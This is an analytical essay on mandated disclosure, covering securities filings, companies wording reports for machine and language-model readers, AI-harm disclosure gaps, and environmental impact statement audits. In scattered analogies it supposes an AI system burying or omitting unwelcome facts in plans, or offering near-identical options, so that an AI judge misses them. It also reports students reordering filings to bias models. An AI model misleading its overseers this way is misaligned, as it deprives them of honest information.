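Researchers drew one comparison from the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964. Companies listed on a stock exchange had been required to publish regular reports since 1934, but companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers, had no such duty. The amendments extended it to the larger over-the-counter companies, which now had to give shareholders audited accounts, information before shareholder meetings, and details of what insiders owned and traded.

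Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares in the most affected companies returned about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. In a 2005 draft, Greenstone and colleagues also found that, from the bill's proposal until it took effect, the most affected companies outperformed listed companies, whose duties had not changed, by 11.5% to 22.1%.

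Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the rules' benefits, measured by stock returns, substantially outweighed the cost of compliance. The evidence is convincing that shareholders gained. But some of their gain may have come from company insiders, who perhaps found it harder to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, and the researchers could not tell how much. Such a transfer would not be a gain for the economy as a whole.

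A later rule, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, made mine owners that file with the SEC include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, but Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that repeating them in financial reports had real effects. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* gives the figures from their working paper, which examined 151 SEC-registered mine owners. At mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% per hour of inspection and injuries fell by 13%, compared with mines outside it, and productivity also fell.

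One likely reason is that investors began to notice the records. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average ($3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion) when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which requires an owner to withdraw miners from a dangerous area. This is hard to reconcile with the "total mix" test of materiality, under which a fact that is already public may add nothing. The rule also required counts of violations, orders and deaths, which left owners little room for vague language.

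### Longer reports and generic warnings

Companies have more freedom with the prose in their annual reports. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) studied how US companies' annual reports on SEC Form 10-K changed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate, measured by phrases that recur across many companies' reports, increased. Companies also repeated more text from one year to the next, and specific details such as names, dates and amounts made up a smaller share of the text.

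To find out what filled the extra pages, Dyer and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts text into topics according to which words tend to occur together. Of 150 topics, three accounted for nearly all of the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets at current market prices. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of the growth, though much of the text companies added in response was generic.

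In 2005, the SEC extended the requirement to disclose risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports. Atkins, then a commissioner, recalls that the regulators expected the section to run two or three pages, according to Mondaq. It is now one of the longest sections in an annual report, and he calls it "written by lawyers for lawyers".

A lawyer's advice to add another warning can make financial sense for a company. Suppose the warning costs $1,000 to draft and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a $50 million lawsuit. The expected saving is $5,000, so the company should include it, and the same reasoning applies to each further warning. The calculation leaves out the time readers spend on the warnings, which is no expense to the company.

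Some risk factors are more than boilerplate, however. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risks and gave more space to the kinds they faced.

Companies' warnings about cyberattacks became less informative after 2011. In October of that year, SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks, which told companies to avoid generic warnings that could apply to anyone. Before then, companies that warned of attacks were more likely to suffer one later. Li, No and Wang (2018) found that this link weakened after the guidance, as companies began to give the warning regardless of their exposure.

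Suppose 100 companies out of 1,000 will suffer a breach. At first, 60 of those 100 warn about the risk, and so do 180 of the other 900. A company that warns has a 25% chance (60/240) of a breach, compared with about 5% (40/760) for a company that doesn't. If 95% of each group then warns, the chance is 10% whether or not a company warns, so the warning no longer helps readers judge which companies are more likely to be breached. But the number of breached companies that had warned rises from 60 to 95, so a regulator that counted only those would think disclosure had improved.

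Companies' warnings about AI may also be becoming uninformative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. An AI system's warnings would be just as uninformative if it attached the same forty possible harms to every plan, even if one of them were the loss of night care.

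### Hard prose and unnoticed changes

Feng Li (2008) asked whether companies write less clearly when they have bad news. He analysed more than 50,000 annual reports with the Fog index, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A report that averages 25 words per sentence, with 24% long words, scores 0.4 × (25 + 24) = 19.6 on the Fog index, which is postgraduate level. Li found that companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores. Li also found that among profitable companies, those with clearer reports were more likely to stay profitable.

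The index is a crude tool for financial text. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald pointed out in 2014 that it counts words such as "company" and "operations" as difficult, although investors know them. Li's other measure, the length of the report, doesn't have this flaw.

Readers can also miss bad news that a company discloses in plain language. In "Lazy Prices" (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each US company's quarterly and annual filings from 1995 to 2014 with its filings from a year earlier. Companies tend to reuse last year's text, so a change usually means that something has happened. Most changes reflected bad news, and changes to the text predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies.

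Share prices hardly moved when the changed filings came out, but they fell over the following months as the news reached investors by other routes. In the most successful version of the test, an investor who bet against companies that changed their text and bought those that didn't would have earned 1.88% a month more than standard risk models predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

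The investors in this study could have compared the two years' filings, but apparently few did. A judge that sees only the final version of a plan can't make such a comparison. If an earlier draft of the hospital plan mentioned night care and the final draft didn't, comparing the two would reveal the omission.

### How companies write for machine readers

Investors increasingly use software to read filings. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, cite an estimate from "Lazy Prices" that annual reports grew fivefold between 2005 and 2017. Dyer and colleagues found much slower growth, so the two estimates probably count different things. On either estimate, few people could read every report.

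Cao and colleagues studied whether companies changed their writing as a result. The SEC's records show which internet addresses downloaded each filing. The researchers classified an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Half of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

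A download doesn't prove that software analysed the text, but the results are consistent with machine downloads being a measure of such analysis. Companies that could expect more machine downloads, based on their earlier filings, published reports that were easier for software to process, for example with clearly marked tables. Downloads by people were not related to how easily software could process the reports. Trading in a company's shares also began sooner after a filing if machines downloaded its reports heavily.

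Making tables easier to process is harmless and probably useful. The researchers also wanted to know whether companies avoided words that software scores as negative. For years, analysts had measured a text's tone by counting words from a general psychological dictionary compiled at Harvard. But almost three quarters of the words it lists as negative, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and it became the leading list for software that scores filings.

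The list's publication in 2011 created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some companies and not others. Before then, companies could not have tailored their language to the list, except by using a draft that had circulated since 2009. Afterwards, companies with many machine readers had more reason to avoid the listed words than companies with few. If the companies with many machine readers had simply adopted a more positive tone overall, they would also have used fewer of the negative words in the Harvard dictionary.

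Cao and colleagues compared reports from before 2011 with those from 2012 onwards. Until 2011, the gap between scores on the two lists had followed similar trends in both groups of companies. Then companies with many machine readers began to use fewer of the newly listed words. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads, a typical difference between companies, went with about 0.1 fewer listed words per 100. The average was 1.63 per 100, so a 50,000-word report would contain roughly 765 listed words instead of 815.

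A human reader would be unlikely to notice such a small change. Words from the Harvard dictionary did not decline in the same way. In a 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues suggest that managers may have replaced listed words with synonyms that only the Harvard dictionary counts as negative. The words that companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted".

Companies may also have had less bad news to report as they recovered from the financial crisis, but the result held when the researchers controlled for corrected accounts, restructurings and dismissed chief executives. They also found that companies about to raise money cut more of their negative words, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut fewer. This suggests that companies weighed the benefits of a better score against the danger of being sued.

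Companies seem to have adapted to a more advanced machine reader in the same way. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that accounts for how the words in a sentence relate. The SEC's download records stopped in 2017, so Cao and colleagues instead estimated how much of each company was owned by investors with AI capabilities. After BERT's release, companies with more of these investors reduced the share of sentences that BERT scored as negative by more than other companies did. This test covers only 2016 to 2019 and uses a less direct measure of machine readers, but it suggests that replacing a word list with a better model doesn't end the problem.

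The share of listed words also predicted stock returns less well after 2011. This may be partly because companies avoided the words, but trading signals often weaken after publication anyway because other investors start to use them.

### Filings written for language models

Today's language models can recognise bad news even when a filing contains no words from a list of negative terms, so choosing synonyms is not enough to get a favourable reading. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports, without naming any, that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Its best evidence is a class exercise by Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a more favourable response from a model solely by reordering a filing's paragraphs. This can work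 because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

The exercise is relevant to AI plans because the reordered filing still contains every fact. Even if a rule required the hospital plan to mention night care, the AI system could put the sentence where the judge was least likely to use it.

Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem looked for signs of writing aimed at machines in actual filings. She examined 80 management discussions, the section in which executives explain the year's results, from 20 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. *Writing MD&A for Robots* (Ervine, 2025) reports that she had two language models score each text on two scales, one for features that suit machines and one for signs of manipulation. The scores for machine-friendly features rose steadily. Manipulation scores were higher at companies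 with weak finances, and by 2024 more than 60% of the companies scored high on both scales.

The finding about weak companies is less impressive than it sounds because one sign of manipulation is upbeat language despite poor results, which a company with good results can't show. The study covered only 20 companies, so it can suggest a trend but can't establish how common it is.

Companies also use AI to write their disclosures, and the evidence on this is more reassuring. *More Than Human* examines earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, in which managers presented results to investors. AI-generated language was more positive than other language but did not appear to help managers mislead investors, and managers with more reason to mislead used less of it. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, found that AI-like text increased in prepared remarks after GPT-4's release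 in 2023 but not in managers' answers to questions, so analysts who ask unexpected questions still tend to get answers that have not been polished with AI.

### Why word counts don't prove intent

A company with bad results might write a hard-to-read report to hide them, or because losses are harder to explain than profits. Robert Bloomfield raised the second possibility in a 2008 commentary on Li's study. Even with honest managers, a company that has closed a division, written down its assets and renegotiated its loans has more to explain than one that had a good year.

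Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) used earnings calls to try to separate language that is complex because the subject is complicated from language that is complex because managers want to obscure something. Analysts on a call have little reason to obscure anything, so the researchers used the complexity of the analysts' language to estimate how complicated the subject was, and treated the remaining complexity in managers' language as possible obfuscation. Investors were better informed when the subject explained the managers' complex language and worse informed when it did not, so complexity alone is a poor sign of concealment.

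Cao's design is stronger than a simple comparison of good and bad years, because a company's results can't explain why it avoided one list of words and not the other. But a word count can't show whether a company dropped a fact or only the word for it. A company that replaced "restatement" with "we corrected our accounts" would score better while still telling investors what happened. The count also can't show whether an executive chose the phrase to influence software or a junior lawyer copied it from a competitor's report.

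An investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) has to prove intent or at least recklessness. Intent matters less in designing rules for AI plans. If the judge comparing an AI's drafts favors those without negative words, best-of-N selection will pick those drafts even though no person or system set out to mislead anyone.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

In a preprint of November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether filings mention the kinds of harm that companies' products go on to cause, which word counts can't show. From three public databases, they collected 9,001 incidents in which an AI system had harmed someone. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used such systems. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

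The study sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on two samples of 100. An incident counted as disclosed if a company involved had already warned of that type of risk and kept the warning, or if it later added such a warning or reported the incident.

For half of the incidents, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved. Disclosure varied widely by kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output, malfunctions and security flaws, but only 2% (4 of 169) of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power.

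In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second, and it still did not mention the second in its next filing.

Companies that mention more types of risk will match more incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the types of risk at random among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain why they warned of so few social harms. The gap was almost as large among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident.

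The matching can also count a general sentence about the risks of AI as disclosure, so the 67% doesn't mean that two thirds of system failures had a useful warning. Companies that had already warned about an incident usually left the warning unchanged afterward or altered it without adding anything about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 1.7% of the incidents.

Disclosure has improved for most types of risk. The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social harms, it was still 96% in the period since 2024.

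The most likely explanation is that securities law makes companies disclose what matters to investors. If a car's driver-assistance system causes a crash, the victims can sue and the regulator can order a recall, so the harm becomes a cost to the company. But if a whole country's news becomes less reliable, no particular person can sue. When companies did disclose a risk of AI malfunctions and similar failures, the only harm they described in 245 of 383 disclosed incidents was to themselves, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue.

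The researchers observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't rule out that some social harms were costly to companies that didn't disclose them. They also note that a missing warning doesn't show that a company broke the law. At a company as large as Alphabet, one incident may be too small to matter to investors, no matter whom it harms. The databases depend on news coverage, and the study leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI.

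None of the incidents involving disinformation or damage to the supply of news led to a later disclosure of the risk. This is a serious problem for supporters of financial materiality, who argue that harm to others eventually reaches a company through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and so will appear in filings written for investors. Allmendinger and colleagues propose either larger penalties for such harms, which would make them matter to investors, or *double materiality*, a standard under which companies must also disclose serious effects on other people.

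The mine safety rule suggests a narrower solution. Congress required companies to disclose mining deaths and safety violations whether or not they posed a financial risk. A similar requirement to disclose withdrawn services would cover the 1,200 patients in the hospital case.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers should stop relying on mandated disclosure, which they consider very common and very unsuccessful. They would therefore see another required item as adding to the problem. Most of their examples concern ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as borrowers with mortgage papers or patients with consent forms.

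They argue that disclosure fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, the company must state them clearly, and the reader must notice, understand and use them. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). They think simpler forms don't solve the problem because the decisions themselves are complicated. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures anyway because each one looks cheap and offends almost nobody, but the disclosures compete for the reader's attention.

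The growth in annual reports and the decline of cybersecurity warnings support this account. But Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that a disclosure law can work even if most readers ignore it, because it can change what the proposer does. For example, few investors can have studied the counts of violations and orders disclosed under the mine safety rule. The disclosures might look like a failure if judged by how many investors understood them, yet the mines had fewer injuries.

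Securities disclosure also has an advantage over a mortgage form, because professionals read it and their trades affect the price everyone pays. This advantage is limited, since "Lazy Prices" found that professionals were slow to notice changes that a simple comparison of two documents would have revealed.

Language models weaken the objection that long filings are too much for anyone to read. Levy told Bloomberg Government that AI makes the campaign against long filings increasingly irrelevant, and Andrew Behar, who runs a shareholder advocacy group, complains that the SEC wants to cut information just as investors become able to handle more of it. Joshua White, the SEC's chief economist, answers that a company still has to verify each disclosure and stand behind it. He is right that faster reading doesn't reduce the cost of checking a fact before publishing it. But this is a better argument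 against items that are expensive to check than against long filings in general, since some facts, such as a hospital's opening hours, cost almost nothing to verify.

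## Audits of environmental impact statements and how agencies narrowed them

Most warnings in company filings are too general for later events to prove them wrong. An environmental impact statement (EIS) predicts what one project will do to one place, so researchers can return years later and check. They call this an audit. The auditor

1. lists every prediction in the statement,
2. sets aside those that are too vague to test, or that assume a design or conditions that never came about,
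3. looks for measurements or witnesses for the rest, and
4. compares each remaining prediction with what happened.

Suppose an EIS for a new road predicts that the water table at the nearest wells will fall by 1 metre within two years. To check this, the auditor needs readings from those wells before and after construction. Readings from similar wells far from the road would help distinguish the road's effect from that of a drought, which would lower the water table at both. If nobody measured the nearest wells, the auditor has to drop the prediction at the third step, however clearly the agency worded it.

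Only a handful of studies have tried to check the predictions in environmental impact statements, according to *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. Two early audits appear in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), the proceedings of a 1985 conference. In one, Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson listed 791 predictions about four British projects (two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir) but could audit only 94 of them, or 12%. The steelworks' design changed after the statement came out, which made 160 of its 220 predictions obsolete. Most of the predictions for the oil terminal at Flotta, in Orkney, described spills under particular conditions that never arose.

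Clark and his colleagues reached a firm verdict on 77 predictions and judged 44 accurate. The reservoir never had a formal EIS. Its predictions came mostly from parliamentary hearings, and the researchers found them no worse than those in the three formal statements.

### What auditors found in 29 US statements

Paul Culhane reported a larger American audit in the same proceedings and, with Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, in the book *Forecasts And Environmental Decision Making* (1987). The team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 impact statements, mostly from the mid-1970s, on projects such as dams, highways and power stations. Less than a quarter of the forecasts included a number, and only one included a numerical probability. When agencies said how important an effect would be, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

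The researchers then checked 239 of the forecasts against official records and 120 interviews. They rated 65 (27%) as close to what happened. Another 64 were right only because they were so vague. Just 15 (6%) were plainly inconsistent with events, and most of the rest were partly right or trivial.

One of the close forecasts was for Paint Creek Dam in Ohio. The Army Corps of Engineers predicted that the reservoir's deep water would lose its oxygen in warm months, and years of readings confirmed it. One of the least accurate was for a housing development in Virginia, just north of a firing range. The impact statement declared that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range", but in April 1983 military police hit the new houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets.

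Culhane deliberately chose the double negative "not inaccurate" to sum up the forecasts. Few were demonstrably wrong, but only about a third were tolerably accurate.

### Why 44% and 79% measure different things

In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) found that predictions had an average accuracy of 44%. In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), British researchers judged 79% of the predictions they could audit to be accurate or nearly accurate. Because the first figure is an average accuracy and the second is a share of predictions, they don't show that British forecasters were almost twice as good.

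But the Australian figure is an average of how close the forecasts came, while the British one is the share of forecasts that passed. For example, if a numerical forecast is scored by dividing the smaller of the predicted and actual figures by the larger, a forecast that wells will fall by 1 metre scores 40% when they fall by 2.5 metres. On the same facts, a forecast of only "a slight fall in well levels" might well pass as nearly accurate. A set of forecasts could average 44% on this scale and still get the direction of every effect right.

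Buckley's audit also differed from the British one in keeping only quantified predictions that the data could test, which are the most likely to be found wrong. The British researchers sorted predictions into categories using site visits, interviews and documents, so a prediction presumably didn't need a number to count as accurate.

The three audits that counted predictions came out as follows.

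| Audit | Predictions found | Predictions checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 4 projects | 791 | 94 | 44 accurate, 33 inaccurate, 17 undecided |
| US, 29 statements | 1,105 | 239 | 65 close, 64 right only because vague, 15 plainly wrong, 95 other |
| UK, 28 projects | 865 | 488 | 383 accurate or nearly accurate, 105 inaccurate |

The later British audit could check only 56% of its 865 predictions, and it counted 383 of them as successes. The success rate for all 865 could therefore be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The 44% matches Buckley's figure only by coincidence. The published rate of 79% is a fair estimate for all 865 only if the unchecked predictions were about as accurate as the checked ones. There is reason to doubt that, because vague wording was one of the main things that made predictions uncheckable.

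Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate when they understated how severe an effect would be. They were 53% accurate on average when the effect was as severe as forecast or less so, and 33% accurate when it was worse. On the illustrative scale, a score of 33% means that the harm was three times the predicted size.

### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

A statement for Shepard Park, a group of apartment buildings in St Paul, Minnesota, said the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once held almost 600. As Culhane points out, the forecast would have held whether enrolment fell or doubled.

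An agency that expects the water level in the wells to fall by between 1 and 3 metres can write "1 metre", which may be out by a factor of three, or write that "some wells may be affected", which no measurement can contradict. An auditor will either count the vague forecast as accurate or exclude it from the audit. Either way, the agency's record looks better than if it had given its best estimate. The vague wording isn't necessarily evasive, since an honest scientist who is unsure will also write "may". Nearly three in ten of the American forecasts used words like "may" and "could".

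Peter Duinker argued at the 1985 conference that a quantitative forecast that turns out wrong is better than a qualitative one that can't be tested. His example was a New Brunswick rule that made logging companies preserve 60 to 70% of the forest where deer sheltered each winter, on the assumption that this would maintain the deer population. The companies calculated what the rule cost them and followed it exactly. But nobody forecast how many deer there would be with or without the rule, so nobody could learn whether it worked.

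Culhane disagreed. He wrote that Congress hadn't ordered agencies to write thousands of statements to give auditors tidy data, and that the Shepard Park forecast was perfectly sensible. His objection is reasonable, since a city that knows its school is half empty doesn't need a precise enrolment figure. But a range would have served the city and the auditor equally well. The agency could have written that it expected at most 60 new pupils at a school with room for 300. Duinker's position is stronger where the reader can't tell how much room there is for error, as with the wells or a hospital plan that promises "adequate access" to care.

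Proposers can be more precise when they expect tough questions. Buckley found in 1989 that Australian statements contained far more testable predictions when the project faced a judicial or parliamentary inquiry. Such projects may also have had bigger budgets for scientific work, so the inquiries might not explain the whole difference.

### Harms that no statement mentioned

An audit starts from what the agency wrote, so it is a poor way to find what the agency left out. Auditors can only ask people afterwards about effects that nobody had predicted. Such effects were rare in the available counts. The British audit of 28 projects found six. Culhane's team found three, and the only harmful one was toxic sediment stirred up by dredging in Tacoma harbour, in Washington State. The team also found five effects that agencies had badly understated. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted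 one of these in its comments, but the Corps of Engineers had flatly denied it.

These counts may miss some impacts, because the American researchers relied on people who knew the projects and on records that agencies had kept for other purposes. They could find only nine sets of quantified data on plants and animals. If a fish population declined and nobody had counted the fish, the decline would not appear in any audit. Other reviews found more omissions. Buckley reported many unpredicted impacts in an evaluation of 23 Australian mining projects. In *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, Morrison-Saunders (1996) recorded 75 impacts from six projects in Western Australia and classed 14% of them as unexpected.

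Counting predictions also gives a trivial effect the same weight as a disaster. In another paper from the conference, Hunsaker and Lee compared the accidents discussed in several environmental documents with accidents that later occurred. The statement for the nuclear power station at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, did not describe any accident as serious or complex as the partial meltdown of 1979. An agency that correctly predicted 99 effects on traffic and noise but missed the meltdown would score 99%. Morrison-Saunders makes the same objection to accuracy scores in general.

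### Where a study starts and stops

Agencies and developers can also keep a harm out of a statement by setting narrow limits on the study. Rock from a mine, for example, can produce acidic water for decades or centuries after the mine closes. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined nine statements for mines with this risk. In eight of them, the study period was far shorter than that, and most ended between zero and four years after closure. An accurate forecast for those years could still miss most of the pollution.

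The mines were part of a sample of 68 recent statements from seven jurisdictions, including California, Brazil, and England and Wales. Singh and colleagues read the statements but didn't check the projects' actual effects, so their work complements the audits. The statements reported a median of two significant impacts per project, and all of them relied mainly on professional judgement to decide which impacts were significant. One innocent explanation for the low number, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that environmental review deters bad projects before anyone writes a statement.

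Segmentation narrows the area a study covers rather than the time period. If an agency treats clearing 100 acres of forest as significant, a company that needs to clear 120 acres for a pipeline can apply for four sections of 30 acres each, and every section will fall below the threshold.

The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company expanded a line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey in four projects within a few years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses such pipelines, reviewed one project of about 40 miles on its own and found no significant impact. It argued that the four projects served different customers. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission should have considered the projects together, because they formed a single pipeline and their construction overlapped. The court sent the review back to the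 commission, but the project was already carrying gas by then.

Serving different customers is a real commercial reason to build in stages, so staged construction alone doesn't prove that a company was trying to hide anything. A reader needs to see the other applications to judge, because anyone who reviewed one 40-mile section without them would have found nothing wrong.

### A purpose that only one option fits

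Environmental impact statements have to compare a proposal with alternatives, but the agency's description of the project's purpose determines which alternatives qualify. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps of Engineers accepted that the purpose was to find a single source for both. This definition excluded every plan in which the city and the district drew on separate sources, and it made a large new reservoir look necessary.

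In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the environmental impact statement because the Corps had never examined whether a single water source was needed. A court might be less willing to reject a statement on those grounds today, since the Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* ruling requires judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers.

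An agency can define a project's purpose fairly and still consider too narrow a range of alternatives. In the 1990s the Forest Service planned to give the timber company Weyerhaeuser about 4,300 acres of national forest in Washington State in exchange for about 30,000 acres of the company's land. Its impact statement covered only doing nothing and two almost identical versions of the exchange. The agency had not seriously considered buying the land or restricting how the company could use the forest it received. In *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), a federal appeals court found the range of alternatives inadequate.

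The two near-identical exchanges are relevant to AI plans because seeing several options may reassure a judge. If an AI system offers three versions of a clinic merger, the judge can rank them without considering a plan that keeps both clinics open.

These court cases prove that agencies sometimes narrowed their reviews in these ways, but not how often, because they cover only projects that someone had the money and standing to challenge. A ruling against an agency also doesn't show that its staff meant to hide a better option, since they may have accepted the developer's account of its own needs.

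### Promises that make a harm insignificant

Agencies can also admit that a project would do serious harm and then promise to prevent it. Singh and colleagues found 13 statements that rated impacts both before and after the promised remedies. In these statements, 447 impacts with proposed remedies were rated significant before the remedies were taken into account, and only 22 were rated significant afterward, a drop of 95%.

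None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain that was. In the typical statement, between 5% and 11% of the remedies weren't firm commitments, because they came with phrases such as "where feasible" or "to the extent possible".

An agency can even avoid preparing an EIS by promising remedies, because it can issue a finding of no significant impact if it concludes that the remedies will keep every effect below the threshold of significance. The National Park Service did this in the 1990s when it decided to let 30% more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, and possibly 72% more later. In its assessment, the Park Service listed risks to humpback whales and other wildlife, acknowledged that it didn't know how severe the effects would be, and relied on measures to reduce them. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt* (2001), a federal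 appeals court required a full EIS because the Park Service had little evidence that the measures would work.

The audits suggest that agencies and developers keep most of their promises. Besides forecasts that were themselves about remedies, Culhane's team recorded 15 cases where an agency had carried out a promised measure and one where it hadn't. In Western Australia, Morrison-Saunders found that developers had implemented 92% of the 284 planned measures he recorded. Broken promises therefore seem to be a smaller problem than untested ones. If the hospital plan promised a night bus, the health authority would probably run it, but a sick person might not take it at 3 a.m.

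### Projects with no forecast to audit

Most federal actions never get a detailed forecast. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* analyses a 2025 collection of 120,000 NEPA documents and finds that agencies used categorical exclusions, the lightest form of review, for 91% of energy-related actions. The organisation, which campaigns for low-carbon energy, doesn't allege widespread evasion. It found that larger solar projects were more likely than smaller ones to get a fuller review, which it says is what NEPA intended.

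The 91% is a share of decisions, so it doesn't measure how much of the environmental damage went through the lightest review. A permit to repair a power line counts the same as a permit for a new power station. The share is also uncertain because not all agencies publish their exclusions, and it could be higher if many are unpublished.

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico under a categorical exclusion that later became notorious. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig and releasing millions of barrels of oil. The agency had relied on its broader impact statements about drilling in the Gulf and had written no separate forecast of what a blowout at this well would do.

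An exclusion predicts only that projects of its type do little harm, so it can't be inaccurate in the way a forecast can. To find out how often agencies misuse exclusions, researchers would have to visit the sites of a random sample of excluded projects. The audits described here all began with written predictions, so none of them did this.

### Honest error and strategic misstatement

A wrong forecast can be an honest mistake. The Corps of Engineers based its whole economic case for deepening a channel near Boston on a forecast that larger tankers would use it. Instead, the number of deep-draft ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25, because the power station that received most of them closed at about the time the Corps finished the work. Nothing in the account suggests that the Corps expected the closure.

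Bias across many projects is easier to detect than a lie in one. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated cost at the time of the decision to build with the final cost, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. They reasoned that honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates, and should shrink as forecasters gain experience.

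Almost nine projects in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers doubted that optimism alone explained the overruns, because they did not expect professionals to keep making the same mistake for decades. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, meaning that promoters understated costs to get their projects approved.

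The evidence for a bias is strong, but the step from bias to lying is weaker. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that selection alone can produce overruns. Suppose three projects will each cost $100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate each at $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. The government builds the one with the lowest estimate. The chance that at least one estimate is $80 million is

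1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

So the chosen project runs over budget 70% of the time. It comes in under budget only when all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in 27. The average estimate for the chosen project is about $87 million, although nobody lied and the average estimate for all the projects is exactly right. Best-of-N selection among an AI system's drafts works the same way, so a developer could find that the plans it approves are consistently too optimistic even though the system that writes them has no bias.

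Selection probably doesn't explain everything Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found. The transport researcher Martin Wachs wrote in 1990 that planners and engineers had told him they repeatedly revised forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. Such accounts are better evidence of intent than any comparison of forecasts with results, though they can't establish how common the practice was.

Environmental forecasts don't show the same one-sided pattern. Among the physical and biological effects that Culhane's team checked, eight were smaller than forecast and two were larger. Agencies had missed or badly understated another four harmful effects, so the split was fairly even. In the British audit of four projects, wrong predictions also tended to be about effects that never occurred.

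Environmental scientists may be more honest than promoters of railways, but agencies also have much less need to state a false figure. A railway's cost estimate has to be a number, and the government eventually gets the bill. An agency that would rather not forecast an environmental harm can describe it loosely or leave it outside the scope of the study. American forecasts were least accurate on controversial effects, averaging 2.29 on a four-point scale compared with 2.80 overall. Agencies had the most reason to distort their forecasts of these effects, which may also have been the hardest to predict.

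### Improvements that audits miss

A wrong forecast can also be a sign that the review worked, because an audit of accuracy alone could count a prevented harm as a failed prediction. In the six Western Australian projects, Morrison-Saunders found 150 predictions with no corresponding impact. For about a third of these, he concluded that someone had acted to prevent the impact.

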